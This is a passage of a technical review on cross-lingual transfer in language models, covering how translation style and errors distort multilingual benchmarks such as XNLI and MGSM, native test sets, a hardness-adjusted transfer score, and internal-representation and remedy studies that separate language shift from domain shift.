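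In a second experiment, Artetxe and colleagues used XNLI tests that had been machine-translated back into English, so all the test text was English. XLM-R averaged 77.9% after training on original English, 81.3% after training on English back-translated through Finnish, and 80.5% after training on Finnish. The model fine-tuned on Finnish did better on an English test than the model fine-tuned on original English. Changing the training language while keeping the translated style lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with 3.4 points for changing the style while keeping English.

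If style explains the gains, they should disappear on untranslated text. No untranslated entailment test existed outside English, so Artetxe and colleagues made one. They took premises from five Spanish websites, including a newspaper and a literature blog, and asked native speakers to write the hypotheses. Professional translators then translated the 2,490 items into English.

| Training data | XNLI: original English | XNLI: translated Spanish | New set: original Spanish | New set: translated English |
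|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | 90.5 | 85.5 | 81.0 | 77.5 |
| English via Spanish | 90.3 | 87.1 | 81.4 | 78.6 |
| English via Finnish | 89.7 | 86.5 | 80.8 | 78.8 |
| Spanish | 90.2 | 87.5 | 81.3 | 78.4 |
| Finnish | 90.4 | 87.1 | 81.1 | 78.3 |

Translated training data raised the score on translated Spanish by 1.0 to 2.0 points. On original Spanish, the change was between −0.2 and +0.4, and the standard deviation between runs was about 0.3. Training in Spanish instead of English added only 0.3 points on original Spanish, so the target drop from English to Spanish was close to zero. However, the Spanish training data were translations, and the drop might have been larger if a model trained on original Spanish had scored higher.

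In the first row, the model trained on original English scored 5.0 points lower in Spanish than in English when the Spanish was the translation, but 3.5 points higher in Spanish when the English was the translation. If the effects of language and translation add up and are the same size in both sets, the change of language lowers the score by about 0.75 points and translation lowers it by about 4.25. This estimate is rough because the two sets contain different items, but language is unlikely to account for the whole 5-point drop on XNLI.

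### How translation changes the model's answers

An entailed hypothesis often repeats words from its premise, and models fine-tuned on English learn to treat this overlap as a sign of entailment. XNLI's translators worked on premises and hypotheses separately, so one might write "comité" for "committee" in the premise and another "comisión" in the hypothesis. Both translations are correct, but the two sentences share fewer words than the English pair, and the model becomes less likely to predict entailment.

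A third of the items in every language are entailments. The XLM-R model trained on original English predicted entailment for 32.4% of the English items but only 27.0% of the translated ones, where it predicted neutral too often instead. Artetxe and colleagues adjusted the model's preference for each label until its predictions matched the true frequencies. This raised average accuracy over all 15 languages from 81.0% to 82.4%, although the adjustment added no knowledge of any language. For the model trained on English back-translated through Finnish, the same adjustment added only 0.1 points.

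Training on translations can make a model better at some things and worse at others. On an English test of known weaknesses, training XLM-R on a Finnish translation instead of the original English raised its accuracy from 67.3% to 77.8% on items with misleading word overlap, but lowered it from 78.4% to 64.3% on items about antonyms. The model depended less on surface cues but became worse at distinguishing precise meanings.

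The effect also depends on how the translators worked. For XQuAD, they saw the question and the passage together and could keep the wording consistent. None of the translated training sets changed XLM-R's average on XQuAD by more than half a point. Artetxe and colleagues therefore recommend translating whole documents, or starting from a language other than English so that the English test is also a translation. They also note that one could see the English data as flawed, because its entailments have heavy word overlap, which translation reduces.

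### Basque items written from scratch

A translated test can make a model look worse than it would on the original English, but may make it look better than it would on text that people write in the test language. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, a 2026 case study of Icelandic test sets, warns that models may do well on translated items and still fail on authentic text.

*XNLIeu* (Heredia, Etxaniz and colleagues, 2024) compares the two kinds of test in Basque. The researchers machine-translated XNLI and had professionals correct the result. They also built a native set of 621 new items, with premises from recent Basque news and hypotheses written by native speakers. Fine-tuned models scored 7.3 to 12.0 points lower on the native items in all nine combinations of model and training data. XLM-R-large fine-tuned on English, for example, fell from 81.1% to 73.8%. The paper reports an average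 drop of about 10 points, but its printed scores give an average of 8.9.

But the native items differ from the translated ones in more than language. All the premises come from news, while XNLI also includes transcribed conversation. Many refer to Basque culture, and the annotators had instructions to avoid the shortcuts that models exploit. The Basque word for "no" makes up 1.61% of the words in XNLIeu's contradictory hypotheses but only 0.45% in the native ones, so it is a much weaker clue to the label. Word overlap is also a weaker clue. For the best model, F1 fell by 11.8 points on entailments, compared with 7.4 on contradictions and 6.8 on neutral items, as one would expect if overlap no longer helped.

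Heredia and colleagues prompted three generative models without fine-tuning them and found no such drop, with scores changing by between −1.6 and +2.4 points. If cultural references or natural Basque were the main obstacle, these scores should have dropped too. The shortcuts learned in fine-tuning seem a better explanation, but the prompted models scored only about 50% on both sets, where guessing gives 33%, so their scores had less room to drop.

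The Spanish experiment shows how to check whether the new items are harder. There, too, XLM-R did worse on the new Spanish items (81.0%) than on XNLI's translated Spanish (85.5%). But it also did much worse on the new items in English translation (77.5%) than on XNLI's English (90.5%). Translation can't explain most of that 13-point difference, so the new items were probably harder in any language. Heredia and colleagues report no English translation of their native items, so it is unclear how much of the Basque drop has the same cause.

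Changing the training language while keeping the native test items gives clearer evidence of a drop caused by language. When machine-translated Basque training data replaced English, XLM-R-large rose from 73.8% to 76.4% on the native items and multilingual BERT rose from 52.4% to 62.8%. The test has only 621 items, so the first gain is uncertain, but the second is too large to be noise. The corresponding gain for XLM-R on original Spanish was 0.3 points. Language shift therefore seems to lower scores only slightly for a strong model and a well-covered language, and much more for a language that was scarce in pretraining.

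Differences in content also matter for newer models. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) ranked 29 models on machine translations of MMLU, a large English multiple-choice exam, and on tests written in five Nordic and Baltic languages. The agreement between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order, ranged from 0.89 for tests that share much of MMLU's curriculum to 0.51 for questions about Swedish people and events. Each comparison used only one language, so a change of language can't explain the low figure. Local knowledge may explain it, but the test format may too, because the Swedish test was the only one without answer options.

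### Translation errors in XNLI

Besides the problem of style, some XNLI translations are wrong. In one item, the English premise describes "a pretty scary day" and the hypothesis describes a relaxing one, so the label is contradiction. The Urdu premise, however, describes a beautiful day. A model that no longer predicts contradiction in Urdu is right about the Urdu text, but the test counts its answer as an error.

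*Translation Errors Significantly Impact Low-Resource Languages in Cross-Lingual Learning* (Agrawal, Fazili and Jyothi, 2024) looked for such errors by comparing XNLI's professional translations with new ones from Google Translate. The table shows XLM-R's accuracy after fine-tuning on back-translated English, which already reduces the effect of style. The model scored 89.2% on the original English test.

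| Test text | French | Hindi | Urdu | Swahili | Average of 14 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional translation | 84.5 | 79.6 | 75.6 | 74.7 | 81.7 |
| Machine translation | 86.6 | 83.5 | 82.9 | 78.9 | 84.7 |
| Machine translation, then back into English | 88.0 | 85.9 | 86.1 | 85.4 | 86.5 |

Agrawal and colleagues report that the average gap to English shrank from 7 points to 2.7, with the largest changes in Swahili and Urdu. The starting gap in the table is 7.5. More importantly, the 2.7 comes from the last row, where the test is in English again, so it measures the loss from round-trip translation and includes no change of language.

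The middle row is the fairer comparison because it keeps the test language. In that row, better translations cut the average gap by about 40%, from 7.5 to 4.5 points. The gap fell by more than half in Urdu, from 13.6 to 6.3, but by less than a third in Swahili, from 14.5 to 10.3. Even these reductions may be overstated, because machine translations tend to be more literal than human ones, which can make an item easier for a model trained on English.

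To check whether the professional translations were at fault, Agrawal and colleagues asked native speakers to relabel 200 items in each of three languages. The new labels matched the originals for 90.5% of the English items, 66.5% of the Hindi and 60% of the Urdu. When the speakers relabelled machine translations, agreement rose to 80% in Hindi and 71% in Urdu. Bad translation therefore explains a good part of the mismatch.

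It probably doesn't explain all of it. Pairs of annotators also agreed with each other less in Hindi (0.43) and Urdu (0.37) than in English (0.64), on a scale where 0 is chance. XLM-R matched the inherited labels on the professional translations more often than the native speakers did, at 79.6% in Hindi and 75.6% in Urdu. Either the relabelling was inconsistent, or the model used clues that survive a bad translation, such as negation words. In the second case, some of its correct answers would be weak evidence of how well it understands Hindi or Urdu.

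Agrawal and colleagues found no sign of this problem in Hindi questions from MLQA, a question-answering test. XLM-R's F1 was 78.4 on questions that professionals had translated into Hindi and a machine had translated back into English. It was the same when a machine did both translations.

### Machine translation as a substitute

If machine translations can be more faithful than professional ones, researchers could use them to test languages that have no test set. Choenni and colleagues machine-translated four classification tests, including XNLI, into 198 languages and compared models' accuracy on these versions with their accuracy on professional translations, where those existed. Accuracy differed by 2.6 points on average. The languages also ranked in a similar order, with rank correlations between 0.77 and 0.99 across models and tests. They concluded that machine translation is an acceptable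 substitute for professional translation in this kind of task.

Covering more languages changed some results. On a common-sense test with two answer options, the instruction-tuned model BLOOMz averaged 63.0% over the few low-resource languages in the original test but 54.3% over a much larger selection, so the original selection overstated the model's performance.

However, the difference in some languages is larger than the average of 2.6 points. On the same common-sense test, XLM-R scored 76% on professionally translated Indonesian and 69% on the machine translation, while in Haitian Creole the score rose from 50% to 57%. On XNLI, machine translation raised the Hindi score from 75% to 80% and the Swahili score from 70% to 74%, which fits the errors that Agrawal and colleagues found. Differences of this size matter little for a rough ranking of 198 languages, but they make it hard to measure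 a drop of 3 or 4 points in one language.

The problem in Basque is the opposite of the one in Hindi. XLM-R-large scored 75.4% on the raw machine translation of XNLI and 81.1% after professionals corrected it. Heredia and colleagues found that machine translation had often changed the relation between premise and hypothesis, for example by turning "I live off campus" into its negation. Neither kind of translation is reliably better, so quality has to be checked for each language. Choenni and colleagues warn that their conclusion may hold only for classification, since translation causes more trouble in tasks such as question answering.

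Newer models have made these errors easier to see, because a model that solves nearly every English item should solve nearly every correct translation. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) examined MGSM, a set of 250 school maths problems that professionals translated into ten languages. GPT-5 solved 97.6% of the problems in English but only 80.0% in French, although French is one of the best-covered languages. In French, 2,000 is written as 2.000, and the scoring program read the dot as a decimal point. Correcting the scoring added about 10 points to the French score, and correcting the questions added another 8.4. The final scores were 99.6% in English and 98.4% in French.

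The number format, like the missing spaces in M2QA's Chinese passages, was a fault in the test that looked like a failure of the model. To correct the questions, Peter and colleagues retranslated those that most strong models failed, then checked whether the models could solve the new versions. If the models still failed, the researchers translated the question again or reworded the English original. This procedure finds real errors, but it also removes questions that the models might have failed because of the language. Part of the near-perfect agreement between languages on the corrected set, MGSMv2, therefore comes from how the researchers built it.

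### A transfer score that adjusts for difficulty

With parallel items, researchers can measure how often a model solves a question in another language, given how often it solves the same question in English. *Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues, 2026) introduces the hardness-adjusted transfer (HAT) score, which is based on this comparison.

They pose each question to a model ten times in the source language and ten times in each target language. Let s be the share of correct answers to a question in the source language, and t the share in the target languages. They then fit a straight line through the origin:

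- t = m × s, where m = Σ(s × t) / Σ(s²), summed over all questions
- HAT score = m

In its general form, the score is twice the area under the curve that gives the expected t for each s between 0 and 1. With perfect transfer, t equals s, so the area is one half and the score is 1. If the curve is a straight line through the origin, the score is its slope.

Older measures mix transfer with general ability. Suppose one model solves every question 40% of the time in English and 32% of the time in German, while a second manages 80% and 64%. Both keep four-fifths of their English performance, so both have a HAT score of 0.8. But the second model appears to transfer better if judged by its German accuracy, which is twice as high, and worse if judged by the gap between its languages, which is 16 points instead of 8. A third measure, the share of questions solved in English that are also solved in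 German, would also double, from 32% to 64%, if each attempt were independent.

The same thing happens with real models. On ECLeKTic, a test of facts from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language, accuracy in the target languages was 18.0% for GPT-OSS 20B and 25.4% for GPT-OSS 120B. Both had a HAT score of about 0.82, so the larger model knew more but transferred no better. On MMLU-ProX-Lite, an exam in 29 languages, the gap to English grew from 2.7 points for Gemma-3-1B to 6.4 for Gemma-3-27B. By this measure, transfer got worse with size, but the HAT score rose from 0.58 to 0.77.

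Bajpai and colleagues evaluated 20 models from five families on these two tests and on MGSMv2. Within the Gemma 3 family, transfer improved with size, but more slowly than accuracy in the target languages suggests, partly because the small models transferred better than their accuracy indicated. Four models at the small end of the range had transfer scores between 0.5 and 0.8.

The low end of that range is hard to interpret, however, because with only ten attempts per question, chance variation in s inflates the denominator of the formula. On a test with ten answer options, a model that guessed at random in every language would score about 0.53, even though it would do equally well in all of them. Gemma-3-1B scored 0.58 on a multiple-choice exam, which is not far above that, so part of the apparent improvement with model size may be a statistical artifact.

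The median HAT score rose from 0.90 for older models to 0.97 for newer ones on MGSMv2, and from 0.75 to 0.93 on MMLU-ProX-Lite, but ECLeKTic showed no such trend. Bajpai and colleagues let an algorithm choose which recent models counted as new, which favours finding a difference, but they report that the result also held when they split the models strictly by release date. They acknowledge that newer models may have seen the test questions in training. The way Peter and colleagues corrected MGSMv2 also pushes its scores towards 1.

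How much performance drops when the language changes depends on the task. On ECLeKTic, the average HAT score was 0.79 when the two languages shared a script and 0.62 when they didn't. On the other two tests, the script made almost no difference. Recalling a fact may require the model to match a name across alphabets, while solving a maths problem mostly requires reasoning that works in any language.

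The HAT score corrects for how hard a question is in the source language, but not for a bad translation. If a translation error makes a question unsolvable in Hindi, t falls and the model appears to transfer badly. The score also requires a known source language. XLM-R fine-tuned only on English reasonably meets this requirement, but developers train current chat models on examples in many languages, so nobody outside the developer can say which language a model learned a task in.

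### Four versions of the same test

These studies suggest a control that separates the effect of language from the effect of translation, using four sets of items: the English originals, the same items back-translated through German, the same items translated into German, and new items written by German speakers in the same domain and under the same labelling rules. The same translation system should produce both translated sets.

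| Contrast | What it isolates | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Original minus back-translated English | Translation, within one language | Two translation steps instead of one |
| Back-translated English minus translated German | Language, with translated text on both sides | One more translation step on the English side |
| Translated German minus native German | Translated against native writing | Different items, which may be harder or cover other topics |
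| Original English minus native German | The whole change a user would meet | All of the above |

Agrawal and colleagues report results on the first three sets for XNLI. Averaged over 14 languages, the scores were 89.2% on the original English, 86.5% on the back-translated English and 84.7% on the machine translations. Back-translation therefore lowered the score by 2.7 points, and the change of language lowered it by another 1.8. The second figure is probably too low, because the extra translation step in back-translation had already lowered the English score. The 4.5-point difference between the original English and the machine translations is probably too high, because it includes the effect of translation.

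If translation makes items harder, the language drop for this model should lie between those two values, well below the 7.5 points estimated from the professional translations. The range is 1.4 to 2.6 points for French and 6.5 to 10.3 points for Swahili. A language drop therefore remains after this control, which supports the criterion of separate drops, but it is small for some languages.

The third contrast needs an extra check because native items are never the same as the items they are compared with. Translating them into English, as Artetxe and colleagues did, shows whether they are also harder in English.

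Few researchers run such controls. *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, a 2026 audit of translated Chinese benchmarks, notes that there is still little evidence on how much scores depend on translation cues. The controls matter most for grids like M-ABSA, where the text in every language except English is translated. If machine translation damages informal phone reviews more than restaurant reviews, the model will lose more points on phone reviews in every translated language. This would look like an interaction between language and domain, even if the model handled both shifts equally well. Researchers need back-translated English items in each domain to rule that out.

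## Evidence from model internals and from remedies

Controls for translation can show that performance still drops when only the language changes, but not whether the model fails in a different way than it does in a new domain. Researchers can investigate this by examining how the model represents text, damaging one part of the model, or trying to repair the model.

On a simple account, language shift damages the model's representation of the text, while domain shift damages the link from that representation to the label. Suppose a classifier has learned from English product reviews that "returned" signals a complaint. The cue also works in German if the model represents "zurückgeschickt" much as it represents "returned". If it doesn't, the classifier fails because the model never extracted the meaning. In a film review, the model may represent "the original cast returned" well, but the cue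 points to the wrong label.

### How languages come to share representations

Each layer of a language model computes a vector, called a hidden state, for every piece of the text. In a multilingual model, a sentence and its translation tend to have similar hidden states in the middle layers, even if nobody trained the model to match them. One theory is that a model with limited capacity saves room by storing a concept once instead of once per language. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) builds on this theory and reports that, as pretraining goes on, particular neurons come to respond to the same concept in several languages. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), which compares versions of a model saved during pretraining, also finds that multilingual models gradually merge their features into cross-lingual ones.

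The pretraining texts don't have to match in domain for this to happen. *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models* (2019) pretrained bilingual models on English Wikipedia and either Wikipedia or general web text in the other language, and found that the domain mismatch had only a modest effect on transfer.

The shared representations still carry traces of each language. According to *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations* (2022), languages occupy similar regions once each language's average vector is subtracted. Shifting a hidden state from one language's average to another's was enough to make the model predict words in the target language. Learning a second language can also alter how a model represents the first. *Double Trouble* (2026) compares 40 models, and each bilingual model was trained on English and one of eight other languages. The researchers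 aligned pairs of models on 3,000 common English words, then located 1,000 other English concepts along contrasts such as red versus white. The concepts' positions depended on which other language the model had learned.

Sharing also varies by layer. In *First Align, then Predict*, Muller, Elazar and colleagues (2021) compared the hidden states of sentences and their translations in multilingual BERT, which has 12 layers. The similarity rose up to the fifth layer and then declined. Languages whose hidden states were more similar to those of the fine-tuning language also had smaller transfer gaps, with rank correlations of 0.76 for parsing, 0.75 for part-of-speech tagging and 0.47 for named entity recognition.

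### Three ways a new language can cause failure

First, the model may have seen too little of the language in pretraining to connect it with other languages. In *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Liu and Niehues (2025) used hidden states from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 to pick out a sentence's translation from a set of candidates. The middle layers gave the best results, but average accuracy over 35 languages stayed below 50%, and accuracy for low-resource languages was less than half that average.

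Tokenisation, which splits text into the pieces the model reads, can also cause problems. If the splits cut across meaningful units, the model has to assemble words from fragments that mean little by themselves. This often happens in languages and scripts that were rare in the data used to build the vocabulary.

The third failure occurs at the output, where a generative model may answer fluently but in the wrong language. Researchers call this language confusion. If the scoring program compares the answer's words with those of a German reference answer, a correct answer in English gets almost no credit.

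Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, show that the content of an answer and its language are partly separate inside a model. They took sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another. They copied the hidden state at the end of the prompt from the successful run into the failing run, one layer at a time, and used states from unrelated sentences as a control.

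In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, Qian and Scherrer switched the output to English by copying layer-16 states from successful translations into English. A state from an unrelated sentence worked just as well, so the copied state supplied the language at that layer but no specific content. Content began to transfer at layer 17. On reading questions that the model had failed in one language but answered correctly in another, accuracy was 22% when the matching state was copied at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. States from unrelated questions left accuracy near 25%, the level of guessing. For target languages other than English, the switch mostly occurred around layers 22 to 24. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same order at different depths.

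This explains how a model can arrive at the right content and still answer in the wrong language. It doesn't show that the later layers can reason equally well in any language, because the copied state may already have contained the answer. Qian and Scherrer also studied pretrained models without fine-tuning and changed only the state at the last position of the prompt.

Language confusion is the clearest case of an error specific to language shift, since a change from English reviews to English news is unlikely to make a model answer in French. But it can't explain the drops in classification performance, because there the model chooses from a fixed set of labels.

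### Language features and what they control

Some researchers look for the parts of a model that handle a particular language by using sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into a small number of active components called features. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) finds that features specific to one language lie mostly in the middle to late layers and influence the language of the output. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) compares feature activity on 1,000 English sentences and their translations, and selects the three features that differ most to steer the output language.

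Qian and Scherrer found a few features in Gemma that clearly distinguished Norwegian from Swedish, but changing them at the end of the prompt had almost no effect on the output language. Copying a whole hidden state produced the switch to English, but no set of features they tried could reproduce it. A feature that is active only on German text therefore might not be the reason a model fails in German.

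### What changes inside a model in a new domain

A model's internal representations also differ by domain. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) examined RoBERTa, an English model, before and after fine-tuning. The pretrained model placed each dataset in its own cluster, with its classes mixed together. Fine-tuning separated the classes. For IMDB film reviews, the angle between the average vectors of positive and negative reviews grew from 0.6 to 87 degrees after one pass through the training data, and accuracy rose from 50% to 94%.

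Splitting the cluster made other domains harder to recognise. Uppaal and colleagues tested whether distance from the IMDB reviews could identify items from SST-2, another sentiment dataset with the same labels. They set the threshold so that 95% of the IMDB reviews passed. With the pretrained model, 0.4% of the SST-2 items passed, compared with 62% to 80% after fine-tuning, depending on the training method. From plots of other datasets, they conclude that a fine-tuned model represents unfamiliar text in terms of the classes it was trained on, placing it somewhere between them.

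This fits the idea that domain shift damages the link from representation to label. But Uppaal and colleagues measured how well the model detected shifted text and did not report its accuracy on that text. A model may separate two domains perfectly and still classify both correctly. The pretrained model may also have used a simple cue such as length, because SST-2 consists of single sentences and IMDB of whole reviews.

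Domain traces seem to survive fine-tuning better in generative models. In *Exploring How LLMs Capture and Represent Domain-Specific Knowledge*, Hipolito Garcia, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues (2025) measured the spread of hidden-state values at each layer as models read questions on mathematics, medicine, law and the humanities. The spread varied across layers in a different pattern for each subject, and these patterns changed little in fine-tuned versions of Phi-3-mini and Llama 2. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because this one measured spread across all layers and the other measured distance in a single late layer.

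Errors in different domains may not share a mechanism. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) finds that the neurons whose activity predicts false answers differ between knowledge domains. The explanations it considers include that each domain's facts are in different neurons and that domains such as law and computer code require different kinds of reasoning. If either is correct, "domain shift" refers to several failures.

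Fine-tuning seems to affect domain structure and language structure differently. It rearranged RoBERTa's domain clusters by class, but Liu and Niehues found that it barely changed how well languages matched. In Llama 3, accuracy at finding translations was 39.1% before task training and 39.4% afterwards. The match between languages may therefore come mainly from pretraining, while the cues that fail in a new domain may come mainly from fine-tuning.

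However, a change of language can also make a learned cue fail. XLM-R failed on Chinese passages without spaces partly because it had learned from English that answers begin and end at a space. A change of domain may also cause a failure of representation, because a model that has seen little medical text may fail to represent a clinical note in English, just as it would a sentence in a rare language. The two mechanisms could be distinct even if each shift sometimes triggers both.

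### Damage to the lowest layers

If representing a new language depends on parts of the model that a new domain doesn't need, damaging those parts should increase only the language drop. Muller and colleagues tested this in multilingual BERT. They replaced the pretrained weights of two neighbouring layers with random numbers, fine-tuned the model in English, and compared it with an intact model. Randomizing the two lowest layers reduced parsing accuracy by 1.0 point in English and by an average of 15.8 points in other languages. Randomizing the two highest layers had almost no effect on either.

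They then repeated the test on English text from other domains. The table shows parsing accuracy and how far it drops from the score on the English test that matches the training data.

| Test text | Intact model | Two lowest layers randomised | Drop, intact | Drop, randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, same domain | 90.4 | 89.0 | | |
| English literature | 77.9 | 77.0 | 12.5 | 12.0 |
| English web text | 75.8 | 73.6 | 14.6 | 15.4 |
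| English user posts | 45.9 | 43.9 | 44.5 | 45.1 |
| French translation of the English test | 83.3 | 77.4 | 7.2 | 11.6 |

The language drop grew by more than half, while each domain drop changed by less than one point. This selective change meets the second criterion of distinctness, and it is better evidence than a comparison of two different models because everything except two layers stayed the same. The language drop was initially the smallest of the four, so the effect does not appear only because that drop started out larger. In relative terms, errors on the French text rose by 35%, compared with 4% to 9% in the other English domains.

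The result also counts against a single scale of distance, at least if accuracy indicates distance. User posts were by far the hardest text for the intact model, so on a single scale the damage should have affected them most, but it affected French more. However, these are source drops, so some of the difficulty of user posts may have nothing to do with transfer.

The selective effect might instead come from shared vocabulary. The damaged model was still fine-tuned on English, which could have partly rebuilt its lowest layers for English words but not for French. English literature and user posts would benefit too, because they share many words with the training data. Vocabulary overlap with the training data is a matter of degree for both domains and languages, so an English domain with a very different vocabulary, such as chemistry patents, would make a harder test.

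### Aligning the middle layers during fine-tuning

Liu and Niehues tried to improve the match between languages while fine-tuning a model for a task. They trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B by alternating between two kinds of step:

1. In a task step, the model trains on labelled examples in the usual way, by predicting the next word.
2. In an alignment step, the model reads a batch of sentences paired with their translations. For each sentence, the program averages the hidden states in the middle layer (layer 16 of 32 in Llama) into one vector. Training then pulls each sentence's vector towards that of its translation and away from those of the other sentences.

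For a sentence s and its translation t, the alignment loss is:

- loss = −log [exp(sim(s, t)) / Σ exp(sim(s, v))]

Here sim is the cosine similarity of two averaged vectors, and the sum covers the candidate sentences v in the batch. The loss is small when the true translation is much more similar to s than the alternatives are.

Their main task was slot filling, marking details such as times and places in commands to a voice assistant. They trained on Arabic, Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish and tested on 15 other languages. For alignment, they paired English with five languages that had transferred badly in earlier work (Welsh, Javanese, Japanese, Swahili and Tagalog), using only a few hundred sentence pairs for the lower-resource ones.

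| F1 on slot filling | Llama 3, task only | Llama 3, with alignment | Qwen 2.5, task only | Qwen 2.5, with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five training languages | 76.6 | 77.0 | 76.3 | 77.0 |
| All 15 new languages | 60.2 | 61.7 | 53.5 | 55.3 |
| The five aligned languages | 51.7 | 55.5 | 41.6 | 46.5 |

The gains closed only a small part of the gap between training languages and new ones. New languages in non-Latin scripts gained only 0.5 points with Llama, which Liu and Niehues attribute to poor tokenisation. In translation from English into Hebrew, Japanese and Ukrainian, Llama's quality score (COMET) rose from 79.6 to 80.7, but Qwen's didn't change. In extracting names from longer texts into a structured format, Llama's F1 rose by 0.5 points in new languages and fell by 1.0 in the training languages.

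A closer match between languages probably did not cause all these gains. In Llama, alignment raised the accuracy of finding translations from 39% to 73%. In Qwen's slot-filling experiment, that accuracy stayed at about 21%, yet the five aligned languages gained 4.9 points of F1. In Qwen's translation experiment, the accuracy nearly doubled, but the quality of translations from English did not improve. Placing the alignment loss in Llama's top layer also gave a slightly higher average slot-filling score than placing it in the middle, although the gains were less even across languages.

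Two studies from 2026 reach different conclusions about cross-lingual alignment. In the first, *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Veitsman, Liu and Schütze aligned XLM-R on four language pairs before fine-tuning it in English. When they froze the aligned model and trained only a final layer, aligning whole sentences raised accuracy on sentence classification by 10 to 15 points from a base of 72%. When they fine-tuned the whole model, which scored 88% without alignment, the same alignment changed accuracy by at most one point. They also found that higher alignment scores didn't reliably predict better transfer, and that the weight changes that improve alignment were often nearly unrelated to those that improve task performance.

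Bandarkar, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment for Decoder-Only Models using MoE Routers*, studied models in which a router sends each piece of text to a few of many small networks, called experts. During continued pretraining on translated text, they penalised the model when its middle layers used different experts for a sentence and its translation. The penalty raised the average score by 0.9 points across 14 combinations of model and language, compared with the same training without it. Scores rose in 13 combinations and tied in one. They regard this as causal evidence that alignment helps. When they instead matched the averaged hidden states of a sentence and its translation in one model, Sinhala gained 0.2 points and Hungarian lost 0.5.

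None of these studies, and apparently no other published study, tested whether alignment changes the drop under domain shift. Liu and Niehues varied the domain of the sentence pairs used for alignment, but they measured only how well the model then found translations. It would take little work to compare the models with and without alignment on English text from a new domain. If language shift and domain shift are distinct failures, the domain drop should stay the same. Aligning domains with each other would be harder, because it would require pairs of texts with the same content in different domains, such as product reviews rewritten as film reviews.

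### Unlabelled text from the target

Lai and colleagues tried to repair transfer in document classification without any labels in the target language. They started from XLM, an older multilingual model, with labelled English reviews or news, and used three methods to learn from unlabelled text in the target language and domain:

- Further pretraining: XLM learns to predict hidden words in the unlabelled text. For reviews, Lai and colleagues did this separately for each target, then machine-translated the English training data into the target language.
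- Consistency training: a translation system turns each unlabelled text into English and back, and the classifier learns to give both versions the same label.
- Self-training: the resulting classifier labels the unlabelled text, and a new model trains only on those labels.

Together, the methods cut error rates by an average of 44%. Lai and colleagues also tested the same methods on a change of domain within a single language, between product reviews and reviews of local businesses, in both English and Chinese. This test bears directly on the question of mechanism. The table gives average error rates calculated from their results.

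| What changes | Source labels only | Source labels and all three methods | Target labels only | Target labels and unlabelled text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language of reviews (4 tests) | 13.1% | 6.7% | 9.9% | 6.1% |
| Language of news (5 tests) | 13.0% | 7.6% | 6.4% | 5.4% |
| Kind of review, same language (4 tests) | 12.7% | 5.9% | 10.1% | 5.8% |

Lai and colleagues say they completely closed the gap in the cross-lingual tests, but they compare their best results with models that had target labels and no unlabelled text. In a fairer comparison, where both sets of models get unlabelled text, the target drop falls from 3.2 points to 0.6 for reviews and from 6.6 to 2.2 for news. Russian news had the largest remaining drop, at about 5 points.

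They infer that the gap was largely due to domain, in line with their view that no task is identical in two languages. Two of their results support this. First, unlabelled reviews in the target language helped much more than unlabelled English reviews. With consistency training alone, average error on the French, German and Chinese Amazon reviews fell from 13.2% to 10.6% with target-language text, but only to 12.4% with English text. Second, translating the English training data into the target language didn't reduce errors on reviews when combined with consistency training, as it should have if language had been the main obstacle. In German, it raised the error rate from 10.1% to 11.7%. Translation did help with Spanish news, where the error rate fell from 8.1% to 7.0%, and with Russian news, so this second point holds only for reviews.

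But the unlabelled German reviews could have taught the model what German customers complain about, or simply improved its German. The English comparison can't separate these effects, because it changed both the language and the domain of the unlabelled text. Lai and colleagues would have needed a third set of unlabelled text, such as German news used to improve a classifier of German reviews. Translation may also have failed to help with reviews because it added errors or an unnatural style.

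Later results on Amazon reviews in the same product groups also cast doubt on the inference. Multilingual DeBERTa-v3 lost only 0.8 points when Waldis and Gurevych moved it to a new language, without any unlabelled text from the target. The differences between German and English customers had presumably not shrunk, so much of the gap in older models probably came from weak multilingual pretraining. The comparison isn't exact, because Waldis and Gurevych fine-tuned on several languages at once.

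### From a remedy to a mechanism

The methods of Lai and colleagues work for both shifts, which is evidence against the shifts needing different remedies. The shifts could still have different causes, because further pretraining on target text can improve a model's vocabulary, grammar and subject knowledge all at once, and so might repair two different faults. A few thousand labelled target examples would probably do the same.

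A remedy that works for only one shift would be more informative, but it would not by itself show that the two shifts are distinct failures. Training on German text might repair the drop in German and do nothing for film reviews. It would probably do little for Tamil either, because it supplies information about German. That would not mean German and Tamil fail by different mechanisms. Liu and Niehues' method is selective in this way. With Llama, it added 3.8 points in the five aligned languages but only about 0.4 in the other ten. If it added nothing in a new English domain, that would differ little from its effect on most new languages.

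A remedy for language shift is therefore evidence of separate mechanisms only if it also works on languages it was not built for and does not affect performance drops from domain shift. A remedy for domain shift would likewise have to work on new domains without affecting drops from language shift. Machine translation works for many languages, and it brought classifiers of Nigerian film reviews close to the performance of models trained on human translations. But it removes the language difference from the data, so its success is weak evidence about what goes wrong inside the model.

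Randomising the lowest layers of multilingual BERT harmed transfer to many languages but barely affected transfer to English domains. This is closer to the evidence needed, but it shows only half of a double dissociation, and it comes from damaging the model rather than from a remedy. M2QA's English domain training can't supply the other half because the benchmark doesn't test any domain in English.

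To look for that other half, researchers could edit the English product reviews so that "returned" and similar words appear equally often in positive and negative ones, then fine-tune the same model separately on the original and the edited reviews. If the simple picture is right, the model trained on the edited reviews should have a smaller drop in performance on English film reviews and about the same drop on German product reviews. If the German drop shrank just as much, faulty cues would be part of the language failure too.

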